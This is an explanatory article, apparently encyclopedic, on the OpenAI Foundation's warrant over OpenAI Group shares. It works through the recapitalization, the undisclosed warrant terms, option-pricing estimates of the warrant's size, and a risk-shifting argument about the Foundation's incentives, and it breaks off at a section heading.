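# Incentive effects of the OpenAI Foundation's warrant on OpenAI Group shares

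## The warrant and what is known of its terms

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In October 2025 it received about 26% of the shares of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares only if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

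The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model on safety grounds. The Foundation also owns a warrant that pays nothing unless the company grows very large. Option theory, the branch of finance used to price warrants, implies that their holders can gain from risk, so the warrant might make the Foundation less willing to use its powers to slow the company down. How strong that effect could be depends on terms that OpenAI has mostly kept private.

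### What the recapitalization did

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital. Investors held rights to the subsidiary's future profits up to a cap, and profits above the cap were to go to the nonprofit. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization that replaced these capped interests with ordinary shares, whose returns have no cap. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation.

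The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's web page *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, valued Microsoft's stake at $135 billion and added that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was reportedly taking no shares. Dividing the value of either stake by its percentage gives about $500 billion for the whole company, which is the starting valuation for measuring growth.

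The Foundation's ordinary shares gain and lose value in proportion with everyone else's. Its control of OpenAI Group comes from special voting rights that no other holder has, which let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog group that follows the restructuring, traces these powers to a separate class of shares, the Class N stock. If that description is right, new share issues can reduce the Foundation's 26% stake without weakening its control of the board.

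In *Built to benefit everyone*, published on the day of the recapitalization, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that the Foundation would use its equity to fund philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to what he called AI resilience, meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks. His statement covers the shares the Foundation holds apart from the warrant. Gains on the warrant would presumably fund philanthropy too, since a nonprofit has no owners to pay.

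### Warrants, call options and convex payoffs

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price K, called the exercise price. If the asset's final price S is above K, the holder buys it and gains S − K. Otherwise, the holder lets the option lapse and the payoff is zero.

A warrant in the usual sense is a call option that a company issues on its own shares. When someone exercises a warrant, the company creates new shares, whereas exercising an ordinary option transfers existing ones. The new shares reduce every other holder's percentage of the company, which investors call dilution.

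Suppose a share starts at $1 and a warrant gives the right to buy one share for $10 at the end of fifteen years. These prices are invented for illustration.

| Final share price | Value of one ordinary share | Payoff of one warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $10 | $10 | $0 |
| $15 | $15 | $5 |
| $20 | $20 | $10 |

The warrant holder gains $5 if the share price rises from $10 to $15 and loses nothing if it falls to $5. The owner of an ordinary share would gain or lose $5. The warrant's payoff is called convex because the holder gains more from a large rise than they lose from an equal fall.

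Convexity is why risk can be attractive. For example, on the warrant's last day, the company might choose between a safe course that leaves the share price at the $10 exercise price and a coin toss that sends it to $5 or $15. An ordinary share is worth $10 on average either way, but the warrant is worth nothing under the safe course and $2.50 on average under the coin toss. Risk doesn't always help, even in this simple case. A coin toss between $4 and $6 leaves the warrant worthless because both prices are well below the exercise price. If the warrant still has years to run, a low price has time to recover, so the warrant keeps some value. That value grows with volatility, the yearly standard deviation of a share's returns, which is an input to the standard option pricing formula.

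Besides the warrant, the Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI Group outright. A fall in the share price can greatly reduce the value of that stake even when it barely affects the warrant, so any judgment about the Foundation's incentives has to count both.

### OpenAI's wording and its gaps

OpenAI's headline statement about the warrant is that the Foundation "will receive significant additional equity" if the share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years". In a short list below that statement, OpenAI describes the warrant as "the right to buy shares at a set price". It says the milestone is a share price above the set price, and that the Foundation receives more equity the further the share price exceeds the set price "at expiration (15 years)".

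The largest omission is the number of shares. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objected that nobody outside knows what "significant" means, and Transformer called the missing number conspicuous. OpenAI offers one indirect clue, its claim that the stake and warrant together position the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. The clue is weak because Microsoft held only slightly more than the Foundation at the closing, about 27% against 26%. If neither bought or sold afterwards, a little over one new share for every hundred existing ones would put the Foundation ahead.

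OpenAI also gives no exercise price in dollars. Its list uses "set price" both for what the Foundation would pay and for what the share price must exceed, which most naturally means that both are the same number, ten times the starting price. If so, the payoff rises from zero at the price hurdle, as in the table above. The headline statement would also fit a different contract, in which the Foundation gets a block of shares for little or nothing once the share price exceeds ten times its starting level, so that the payoff jumps at the hurdle.

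A plain warrant covers a fixed number of shares however high the price goes, but the promise of more equity at a higher price makes sense if the company settles the warrant in shares, a method known as net exercise. If the warrant covers N shares at an exercise price of K, and the final share price is S, the Foundation's gain is N × (S − K). The company pays this gain by issuing N × (S − K)/S shares, and the Foundation pays no cash. With K at $10, the Foundation receives about 9% of the N shares at a final price of $11, half at $20, and three quarters at $40.

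Net exercise is an inference from one sentence, but there is also a practical reason to expect it. Buying shares equal to 5% of the original company at ten times the starting price would take $250 billion in cash, which a charity would have trouble raising.

The phrases "after 15 years" and "at expiration" suggest a single test at the end of the term, presumably in October 2040. However, Taylor wrote in his letter that the Foundation gains ownership "as OpenAI's for-profit reaches a valuation milestone", which could mean any day on which the price reaches that milestone. The list deserves more weight because it is more specific, but it does not rule out early exercise, for instance if another company bought OpenAI Group before 2040.

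OpenAI has not explained how the share price would be measured. While the company is private, the measure could be the price in its latest funding round or the price at which employees sell their shares. After a stock market listing, it could be one day's closing price or an average over several months. OpenAI also has not said whether the Foundation may sell the warrant, or pledge it for a loan, before the warrant pays out.

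### Where the contract might be

No public copy of the warrant contract has been found. The people who negotiated it and some of their advisers have presumably seen its terms. According to OpenAI, independent financial advisers counselled the Foundation's board, which approved the recapitalization unanimously. The attorney general of Delaware, who represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the transaction, as the radio station WGMD reported in *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. An adviser judging whether the nonprofit was getting fair value would have needed an estimate of the warrant's value.

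The documents from the two state reviews are mainly about governance. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated the day before the closing, records the state's agreement with the nonprofit on the recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), announced conditions such as advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Not For Private Gain counted twenty concessions across the California memorandum and Delaware's statement of no objection. The ones it treats as central bind the company's directors and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. In September 2026 the group was still asking OpenAI to publish the contract language defining the committee's approval rights, so outsiders cannot check this part of the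 settlement, just as they cannot check the warrant.

The company's charter is unlikely to give the warrant's terms. A charter sets out the classes of shares and their votes, presumably including the Class N stock, but the number of shares under a warrant and their price are normally in a separate agreement. A listing prospectus would be more useful, since companies that sell shares to the public normally disclose their outstanding warrants. OpenAI filed its listing papers confidentially in June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (2026). The company later postponed the listing, and no public prospectus has appeared. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* gives 2027 as the expected year for the listing.

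The trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman put some of OpenAI's internal workings on the record. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. No known trial exhibit contains the warrant's terms.

### The tax filing for 2025

The only dollar figure that may belong to the warrant is about $26.8 billion in rights to shares, from the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times obtained. Press accounts from early December 2026 put the Foundation's total interests in the company at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), split that total into about $140.2 billion of equity and the $26.8 billion of rights.

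It is reasonable to infer that the $26.8 billion is the warrant, because OpenAI has announced no other right of the Foundation to further shares. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, described the holdings as equity and 认股权证 (warrants), but it is a translated summary of an American newspaper's account and so is weak evidence of the filing's wording. EconoTimes does not use the word. Only the filing could confirm this, and it has not surfaced. The newest public return is OpenAI's for 2024, which predates the warrant.

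If the inference holds, the figure sets a minimum for the missing number of shares without any pricing formula. A right to buy a share can never be worth more than the share, so rights worth $26.8 billion must cover at least $26.8 billion of shares, which is 19% of the $140.2 billion plain stake. Assuming that the stake was still 26% of the company and that the filing values both items at the same share price, the warrant covers at least about five new shares for every hundred then in existence. The true number should be considerably higher, because a right that pays only after a tenfold rise in the share price is worth less than the share itself.

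If the Foundation's $140.2 billion in equity was 26% of the company, the whole company was worth about $539 billion. That is 8% more than two months earlier, which is a little surprising because no funding round had set a new price in between. Perhaps the Foundation used an appraisal, or held slightly more than 26%. Neither press account explains how the warrant was valued, and the choice of method can greatly change the result for a fifteen-year right on a private company. The $26.8 billion is therefore a reported estimate of unknown quality.

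### The price hurdle and how far away it is

OpenAI refers to a "valuation milestone" in one sentence and to the share price in the next. On the second, more exact wording, the warrant's hurdle is a price per share. A company's valuation is its share price times its number of shares, so the valuation can rise without the share price rising. If a company worth $500 billion sells $100 billion of new shares at the current price, its valuation rises to $600 billion and its share price stays the same.

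The company must now reach a valuation of about $5.8 trillion to clear the hurdle, because each share must reach ten times its starting price and the company has issued many new shares. Without them, the required valuation would be $5 trillion, ten times the starting valuation of $500 billion. In February 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, according to Nairametrics in *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By March the company had raised $122 billion in all, bringing its valuation to $852 billion including the new money. The number of shares grew by about 17%, the ratio of 852 to 730, and the valuation needed to clear the hurdle rose by the same percentage.

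By then the share price had risen to about 1.46 times its starting level ($730 billion divided by $500 billion), assuming the share count did not change between October and March. If the company issued shares to employees in those months, as technology companies routinely do, the true multiple was somewhat lower.

In September 2026 the press reported talks on a further round at $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion. OpenAI first sought $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion, then cut its plans during a slump in AI shares. On 6 November it closed on the first $11 billion of the round at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, a Bloomberg story in the Hindustan Times. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gives the valuation originally sought as $1.5 trillion. Within a week the total had reached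 $15 billion, according to a CNBC report relayed by Asianet Newsable in *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The round could still grow to $20 billion.

In November the share price was about 2.1 times its starting level. The valuation had risen 2.5 times, from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion, but part of that increase came from the extra shares issued in the March round. The reports do not make clear whether the $1.25 trillion includes the $15 billion of new money, but the price multiple comes to 2.1 either way. The valuation needed to clear the hurdle rose again, to about $5.9 trillion.

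A tenfold rise in fifteen years requires growth of 16.6% a year. The share price has grown much faster than that so far, so from November 2026 it needs to rise about 4.7-fold by October 2040, or just under 12% a year. This calculation uses a price that a few investors negotiated in a falling market, more than a tenth below what the company had first asked. The next funding round could raise or lower the required rate by a percentage point or more.

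Dilution has also reduced the Foundation's percentage stake, excluding the warrant. If the Foundation neither bought nor sold shares, its stake had fallen from 26% to about 22% after the March round, and was worth roughly $190 billion at that round's price. This is consistent with Not For Private Gain's figure of close to $200 billion for the stake in September. At November's price, the same shares were worth about $275 billion. The stake's value therefore more than doubled even as the percentage fell, and value is what matters to a charity that wants to spend the money.

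OpenAI Group is likely to issue more shares. *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (CNA, 2026) cites a report that the company would use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Raising $40 billion by selling shares at the November valuation would add about 3% to the share count. Paying employees in stock adds shares more steadily. Interfax-Ukraine put the cost of stock-based pay at $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 1% of the company a year. If the share count grew by only 2% a year until 2040, the company would have to be worth about $7.8 trillion to clear the hurdle, and the Foundation's stake, excluding the warrant, would have fallen below 17%.

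## What the warrant is worth as an option

An option formula can estimate what each share promised by the warrant was worth when the Foundation received it. Dividing the $26.8 billion in the tax filing by that estimate gives the missing number of shares. The estimate depends on the warrant's form, which is unknown. The warrant either grants free shares once the price passes the hurdle or is an ordinary call option with its exercise price at the hurdle.

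### How option pricing works

*The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, 1973) and *Theory of Rational Option Pricing* (Robert Merton, 1973) set out the standard method for valuing options. A trader can often copy an option's payoff by borrowing money and buying shares. The option should then cost as much as the copy. Otherwise, someone could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference without risk.

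Suppose a share costs $1 and will be worth either $2 or $0.50 in a year, and that loans carry no interest. An option to buy the share for $1 at the end of the year will pay either $1 or nothing. A trader can get the same payoff by borrowing 33 cents, adding 33 cents of their own and buying two thirds of a share. If the share rises, the holding is worth $1.33, which leaves $1 after repaying the loan. If the share falls, the holding is worth 33 cents, which repays the loan and leaves nothing. The option is worth 33 cents because that is how much of their own money the trader needs to get the same payoff.

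This calculation doesn't use the chance that the share will rise. Someone who thinks a rise is very likely should still pay no more than 33 cents for the option, because the copy costs 33 cents whatever they believe.

Black and Scholes applied the same reasoning to a share whose price moves continuously, so the trader has to keep adjusting the copy. They assumed that volatility is known and constant, that the price never jumps, that the interest rate is fixed, that the share pays no dividends, and that anyone can trade and borrow without cost. Merton showed how to relax some of these assumptions, including those about dividends and the interest rate.

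### Free shares above the hurdle

Suppose first that the Foundation receives N shares at no cost if the share price is above the hurdle at the end of year 15, and nothing otherwise. Traders call this an asset-or-nothing option. Its value today is

N × S × Φ(d1), where d1 = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ × √T)

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of shares the warrant covers.
- S is the share price today, set at $1 for the starting price. (In the earlier payoff examples, S was the final price.)
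- K is the price hurdle, $10.
- T is the time to expiry, 15 years.
- r is the yearly interest rate on a safe loan, here 4.5%, compounded continuously. That was close to the yield on long-term US government bonds when the Foundation received the warrant.
- σ is the volatility.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x.

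At a volatility of 40%, the numerator of d1 is ln(1/10) + (0.045 + 0.08) × 15 = −2.303 + 1.875 = −0.428, and the denominator is 0.4 × √15 = 1.549. So d1 is −0.276, and Φ(−0.276) is 0.39. Each promised share is therefore worth about 39 cents when an ordinary share costs $1.

An ordinary share that pays no dividends is worth $1 today because of what it might be worth in year 15. Φ(d1) is the fraction of that $1 that comes from outcomes above the hurdle. The warrant holder receives the share's value in those outcomes and nothing in the others.

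The formula also contains a probability that the warrant pays, Φ(d2), where d2 = d1 − σ√T. At 40% volatility, d2 is −1.825 and the probability is 3.4%.

Nobody knows OpenAI's volatility over fifteen years. As a rough guide, 40% would suit a fairly volatile large technology company, while 80% is more typical of a young company whose survival is in doubt. The same calculation at three volatilities gives these results:

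| Volatility | Value today of each promised share | Model's probability of payment | Average final share price if the warrant pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.39 | 3.4% | $23 |
| 60% | $0.68 | 3.1% | $43 |
| 80% | $0.85 | 1.9% | $87 |

The warrant's value also depends on interest rates and dividends. At 40% volatility, lowering the interest rate to 3.5% reduces the value from 39 cents to 35. A dividend of 1% of the share price each year would reduce it to 31 cents, because a warrant holder normally misses dividends paid before expiry. OpenAI is far from paying dividends now, but a company worth more than $5 trillion might well pay them in the 2030s.

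### Why the value rises while the chance of payment falls

In the table, raising volatility from 40% to 80% more than doubles the value of a promised share, even though it cuts the chance of payment by almost half, because the shares are worth much more when the warrant does pay. At 40% volatility, the warrant pays 3.4% of the time, and the shares are then worth about $22.60 each on average. At 80%, it pays 1.9% of the time, and the shares are then worth about $87 each on average. Multiplying each probability by its average price, and by 0.51 to convert money in year 15 into money today, gives values of 39 cents and 85 cents per promised share.

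The chance of payment falls because larger swings lower the typical outcome even when the average stays the same. A $1 share that gains 40% and then loses 40% ends at 84 cents. With 80% swings, it ends at 36 cents. The average doesn't fall because two gains in a row would raise the share to $1.96 with 40% swings and $3.24 with 80% swings.

Over fifteen years, the average final price in the model is $1.96 at every volatility, because the average grows at 4.5% a year. The median price, however, falls from 59 cents at 40% volatility to 13 cents at 60% and less than 2 cents at 80%. At the highest volatility, the company is almost worthless in most outcomes, and a few enormous successes account for most of the average. A right that pays only after a tenfold rise captures most of the value of those successes.

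### The model's probability and a forecast

The formula assumes that the share's expected growth equals the interest rate on a safe loan, whatever investors really expect, so the 3.4% is not an estimate of how likely OpenAI's share price is to rise tenfold. The assumption still gives the right option price because the cost of copying the option does not depend on expected growth. In the one-year example above, the formula would put the chance of a rise at one third, the only chance that makes a $1 share worth $1 on average after a year. The option would still be worth 33 cents if the real chance were 60%.

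To forecast whether the warrant will pay, replace r in d2 with the growth rate that investors actually expect. Suppose they expect the share price to grow by 15% a year, compounded continuously, because they want a higher return for taking the risk. The chance of payment is then about 21% at 40% volatility, 12% at 60% and 6% at 80%. The average final price is about $9.50, just short of the hurdle. Even someone who expects the share price to grow almost tenfold on average should therefore think the warrant will probably pay nothing.

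These chances are as of the recapitalization, and the share price has roughly doubled since. The 15% rate is only an illustration. Someone who believes that AGI will arrive soon and that OpenAI will capture much of its value would use a higher rate and get a much higher chance. The Foundation's leaders will presumably judge the warrant by their own forecast, so the model's 3.4% is a poor guide to how likely they think a payout is.

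### An ordinary call with the exercise price at the hurdle

OpenAI's description of the warrant as a right to buy shares at a "set price" fits an ordinary call better than free shares. The Foundation would then gain the final price minus $10 on each share, and the value today is

N × [S × Φ(d1) − K × e^(−rT) × Φ(d2)]

The first term is the value of the free shares. The second subtracts the exercise price, discounted to today's money by the factor e^(−rT) and multiplied by the model's probability that the holder pays it. Net exercise gives the same value.

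An ordinary call is worth about 22 cents per share at 40% volatility, 52 cents at 60% and 75 cents at 80%. The exercise price removes nearly half the value at 40% volatility but only about a ninth at 80%. Paying $10 uses up most of the value of a share that finishes at $11, but little of the value of one that finishes at $87.

Taylor's letter could also mean that the Foundation receives free shares on the first day the price reaches the hurdle, even if the price later falls back. A promised share would then be worth about 52, 81 or 93 cents at the three volatilities. With an ordinary call, the right to exercise early would add no value if the share pays no dividends, because Merton showed that early exercise then gains nothing.

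### How many shares the reported value implies

The $26.8 billion was about 5% of the company's total value, so the warrant must cover new shares equal to at least 5% of those in existence. Dividing 5% by the value of a promised share, as a fraction of an existing share's value, gives an estimate of how many the warrant covers. If the promised shares are free and volatility is 40%, that fraction is 0.39, and the estimate is about 13% of the shares in existence.

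| Volatility | Free shares, tested at year 15 | Free shares, tested every day | Ordinary call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13% | 10% | 23% |
| 60% | 7% | 6% | 10% |
| 80% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

*New shares covered by the warrant, as a percentage of the shares existing at the end of 2025, if the warrant was worth $26.8 billion.*

These estimates use the price and remaining term on the day of the recapitalization, but the filing describes the position two months later. Using the later date and treating the company's 8% gain in value as a rise in the share price lowers the estimates by about one percentage point or less.

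The ordinary-call column deserves the most weight because it matches OpenAI's more specific wording. Volatility also matters most in this column, where the figures range from 7% to 23%. An appraiser who assumed low volatility would need a much larger warrant to reach $26.8 billion than one who assumed high volatility. Readers therefore cannot infer the number of shares from the reported value without knowing what volatility the appraiser assumed.

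If the company had issued no other shares, a warrant for 13% in free shares would add about eight percentage points to the Foundation's ownership. The Foundation would own 26 of every 100 existing shares plus 13 new ones, or about 34% of the enlarged total. The gain is less than 13 points partly because the new shares enlarge the total, and partly because the Foundation, as one of the company's largest shareholders, bears about a quarter of the dilution from its own warrant. At 60% volatility, with 7% in free shares, its ownership would rise to about 31%.

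The $26.8 billion could also be the market value of the shares that the warrant covers, in which case the warrant itself would be worth less. That is the literal reading of The New York Times's phrase "rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares", which is reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes instead treats the figure as the value of the warrant, and the reported total of $167 billion includes it on that basis.

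On the literal reading, the warrant covers new shares equal to 4.97% of the company. This figure may be so close to 5% because the negotiators chose 5% and the Foundation's accountants counted each promised share at the full share price, or it may be a coincidence, especially as the 26% used in the calculation is rounded. If the literal reading is right, the warrant was worth much less than $26.8 billion. At 40% volatility, the formula gives about $10 billion if the shares are free and $6 billion if the warrant is an ordinary call.

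### Searching for OpenAI's own valuation

No published account explains how OpenAI or the Foundation valued the warrant. The most promising source is OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which leaked in June 2026. Ed Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI recorded a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the fair value of "convertible interests and warrant liability".

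A warrant liability is the estimated value of warrants that a company has issued and must treat as a debt under accounting rules. The company revalues the liability regularly and records any increase as a loss, even though it pays out no cash. The Foundation's warrant could be recorded this way, but so could a warrant issued to an investor or a supplier. Zitron did not name the holder or give the assumptions behind the valuation.

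The Financial Times, which verified the documents, attributed most of the accounting loss to the rising value of convertible interests that investors held before the recapitalization. In the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (2026), a person familiar with the matter explained that accounting rules treated these interests as liabilities, so the increase produced a charge of roughly $30 billion. The quoted passage does not mention the Foundation's warrant.

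It would be a mistake to attribute the roughly $11.5 billion difference between $41.55 billion and $30 billion to the warrant, because the two figures may describe the same charges measured differently. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of the newspaper's report, OpenAI's net loss was $38.5 billion, or $8 billion without restructuring charges and other non-cash items, a difference that is also about $30 billion. However, the $38.5 billion excludes nearly $22 billion of losses that OpenAI assigned to other holders of interests in the business, while the $41.55 billion is measured before that deduction.

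The size of the remainder is also a poor match for the Foundation's warrant. If the warrant was worth $26.8 billion at the end of the year, the formula implies that an 8% rise in the share price since October had added only $2 billion to $3 billion to its value. The newspaper's source also did not expect the charge to recur, but a liability for the warrant would lead to further charges whenever the share price rose. That expectation concerned the investors' interests, so it is only weak evidence about the warrant. Still, there is no good reason to use any part of the $41.55 billion as a value for the warrant.

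### Limits of the model

The hedging argument fails in practice for OpenAI. Copying the warrant would require buying and selling the company's shares continuously for fifteen years, and a trader who thought the warrant too expensive would need to bet against it. Neither is possible while the shares are private and the warrant does not trade. The formula is still a consistent way to compare assumptions, but no trader can force the warrant's price to match its result.

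Even the share price is uncertain. Ebrahim (2026), a Tufts University scholar, noted that the reported value of the Foundation's stake is only an estimate because the company has no publicly traded shares. The March 2026 funding round valued the company at $852 billion, close to the roughly $834 billion valuation in June on Nasdaq Private Market, where investors trade shares in private companies. A larger problem than this small gap is that investors in private companies often receive protections that ordinary shares lack, so the price they pay can overstate what an ordinary share is worth.

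Volatility is even harder to estimate, because a handful of funding rounds cannot show how much a share price moves from day to day. A stock market listing would help. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, has already listed, and its shares fell below the listing price before rising to 45% above it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Such swings make high volatility plausible for the next few years but are little guide to the 2030s. Options on listed shares would not help with those later years either, since they rarely run for more than about three years.

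A constant volatility of 80% for fifteen years is probably too high. On that assumption, 61 cents of every dollar paid for an ordinary OpenAI share would be for outcomes in which the price rises more than a hundredfold. The company would then be worth over $50 trillion, well above the yearly output of the United States. Under the model, the chance of this is only about one in four hundred, and it is hard to believe most of OpenAI's investors are paying for that. Shares also tend to become less volatile as companies mature. If volatility were 80% for three years and 40% for the next twelve, the formula would give the same result as a constant 51%. A free share would then be worth about 56 cents, and the reported value would imply a warrant for about 9% of the company.

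The formula also assumes that prices never jump, which is doubtful. Many small jumps in different directions over fifteen years would barely reduce its accuracy, since their combined effect resembles ordinary volatility. But OpenAI's value may depend on a few decisive events, such as a technical breakthrough, a ban on its main product or a failure to pay for the roughly $750 billion of computing power it has agreed to buy by the end of the decade.

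The warrant's value depends heavily on the distribution of possible outcomes, so it cannot be worked out from today's share price alone. Suppose the company's shares will either become worthless or rise fiftyfold. A free share under the warrant is then worth exactly as much as an ordinary share, because both pay out only if the shares rise fiftyfold. If the shares can rise ninefold at most, the warrant is worthless. Today's share price could be $1 in either situation.

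An appraiser would probably also reduce the value because the Foundation may be unable to sell the warrant. The size of this reduction, called a discount for lack of marketability, is a matter of judgment. If the $26.8 billion already includes a 25% discount, the warrant was worth about $35.7 billion before it, and every share count in the table above rises by a third. The 23% for an ordinary call at 40% volatility would become 30%.

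Other instruments in the AI industry raise similar difficulties. National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) warned economists who testify in pay disputes that AI executives often hold instruments that "resist standard analytical approaches". Its main example is OpenAI's former profit participation units, which gave employees a capped share of profits. The Foundation's warrant has no known cap, a longer term than most employee options, and a much higher hurdle.

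Finally, the formula assumes that the holder of an option cannot influence the share's volatility. This is reasonable for a trader with a few options on a large listed company, but the Foundation appoints the directors who decide how much risk OpenAI Group takes.

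## The view that the warrant rewards risky growth

If bigger risks make the warrant more valuable, the Foundation has a financial reason to let the company take them. On this view, that reason is strong enough to make the Foundation less willing to restrain the company. Nobody appears to have argued this about OpenAI's warrant in print. The argument is inferred from theory, and outsiders have not read the warrant contract.

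### Why limited losses make risk attractive

In economics, risk shifting means choosing a riskier course because one keeps the gains while others bear much of the loss. Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the classic account in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*. They imagined an entrepreneur who has put $10,000 into a firm and wants to borrow $100 million. They argued that no lender would agree, because the owner would then favour projects with huge payoffs and little chance of success, keeping most of the gain if they worked and leaving the lenders most of the loss if they failed. They compared this to playing poker on borrowed money when your own losses can't exceed a small stake.

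Option theory makes the point exact. Suppose a firm must repay its lenders $100 on a fixed date. If the firm is worth more than that on the day, the owner repays the debt and keeps the rest. If it is worth less, the lenders take the firm and the owner gets nothing. The owner therefore holds a call option on the firm, with an exercise price of $100. These invented figures show how the owner's choice of project divides the firm's value:

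| Project | Final value of the firm | Owner's average | Lenders' average | Firm's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $100 for certain | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Risky, same average | $150 or $50, equally likely | $25 | $75 | $100 |
| Risky, lower average | $140 or $40, equally likely | $20 | $70 | $90 |

The second project creates no value, but it moves $25 from the lenders to the owner. The third destroys $10 of value, and the owner still prefers it to the safe project. Jensen and Meckling's general rule is that the owner's gain equals the lenders' loss minus the fall in the firm's total value. In the third project, the owner gains $20, which is the lenders' $30 loss minus the $10 fall in value.

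Lenders who expect the owner to take the risky project can protect themselves by lending less against the same promised repayment, so the owner bears the cost of their distrust. *The option pricing model and the risk factor of stock*, by Galai and Masulis, shows that unanticipated changes in a firm's assets and financing can affect its debt and its shares differently. Lenders can also write limits into the loan contract, but Jensen and Meckling thought it almost impossible to cover every risky decision in advance unless the lenders ran the firm themselves.

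It is less clear how often any of this happens. The economists Eugene Fama and Merton Miller had already worked through a similar example and thought the conflict was probably unimportant in practice, because an investment worth more than it costs usually helps both lenders and shareholders. Jensen and Meckling replied that only evidence could settle the question. The closest evidence on the warrant's effects comes from studies of executives paid in options.

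Unlike an indebted owner, the Foundation has a plain stake that loses value with every fall in the share price. If it held only that stake and cared only about the average result, it would be indifferent between a safe and a risky course with the same average price. Adding a warrant of any size would make it prefer the course with the higher average gain above the hurdle. But it would accept a lower average price only if the warrant were large enough to make up for the plain stake's loss.

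### A cautious course and a bold one

Suppose the company has 100 shares, the Foundation owns 26 of them, and the share price starts at 1, with the hurdle at 10. A cautious strategy leads to a certain price of 6 at year 15. A bold strategy has a 10% chance of reaching 40 and a 90% chance of ending at 1, for an average of 4.9. With a starting valuation of $500 billion, a price of 6 corresponds to a valuation of $3 trillion, and a price of 40 to $20 trillion.

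The plain stake is worth 26 × 6 = 156 under the cautious course and 26 × 4.9 = 127.4 on average under the bold one. Without the warrant, the Foundation is better off by an average of 28.6 under the cautious course.

The warrant pays nothing at a price of 6. Under the bold course, each share the Foundation receives from it has a 10% chance of being worth 40, which adds 4 on average. The warrant therefore reverses the choice once the Foundation receives more than about 7.2 shares (28.6 / 4). If the warrant grants free shares, it has to cover about 7.2. If it is an ordinary call with net exercise, the Foundation receives three quarters of the covered shares at a price of 40, so the warrant has to cover about 9.5.

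Both figures fall inside the range implied by the $26.8 billion in the tax filing. At 40% volatility, the reported value implies 13 free shares, or an ordinary call option on 23 shares, for every 100 existing shares, which is well above what the example needs. At 60% volatility, the implied numbers are almost exactly at the threshold. At 80% they are too low, as is the 5% of the company that the filing implies if read literally. The one published figure therefore isn't enough to tell whether the warrant is big enough to reverse even this simple choice.

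The calculation also leaves out dilution from the warrant's own shares. If 40 is the price before the company issues them, the new shares reduce the value of the Foundation's existing 26 shares. The threshold then rises to about 10.7 shares received, or 14.8 covered by an ordinary call, and only the estimates at 40% volatility exceed it.

Once dilution is counted, the bold course benefits the Foundation at the other shareholders' expense. With 13 free shares, the Foundation's whole holding is worth about 161.5 on average under the bold course, 5.5 more than under the cautious one. The company's average value is 110 lower, at 490 instead of 600, and the other shareholders lose 115.5. The Foundation's gain again equals the others' loss minus the fall in total value, but here the losses fall on Microsoft, the employees and the other investors instead of the lenders.

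The 10% chance of success matters a great deal in this example. Leaving dilution aside again, the bold course becomes the better one for the Foundation at these chances:

| Shares the warrant brings | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8% |
| 5 | 10.7% |
| 7.2 | 10.0% |
| 13 | 8.5% |

A warrant that brings 13 shares changes the decision only if the chance of a fortyfold rise is between 8.5% and 12.8%. Above that range, the risky option is better for the Foundation even without the warrant, and below it, the cautious option is better even with the warrant. The range is narrow, which suggests that the warrant would change few decisions. But nobody can estimate the chance to within four percentage points, so directors who would like the money could settle on 11% without being obviously wrong.

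### Whether the risky course is the dangerous one

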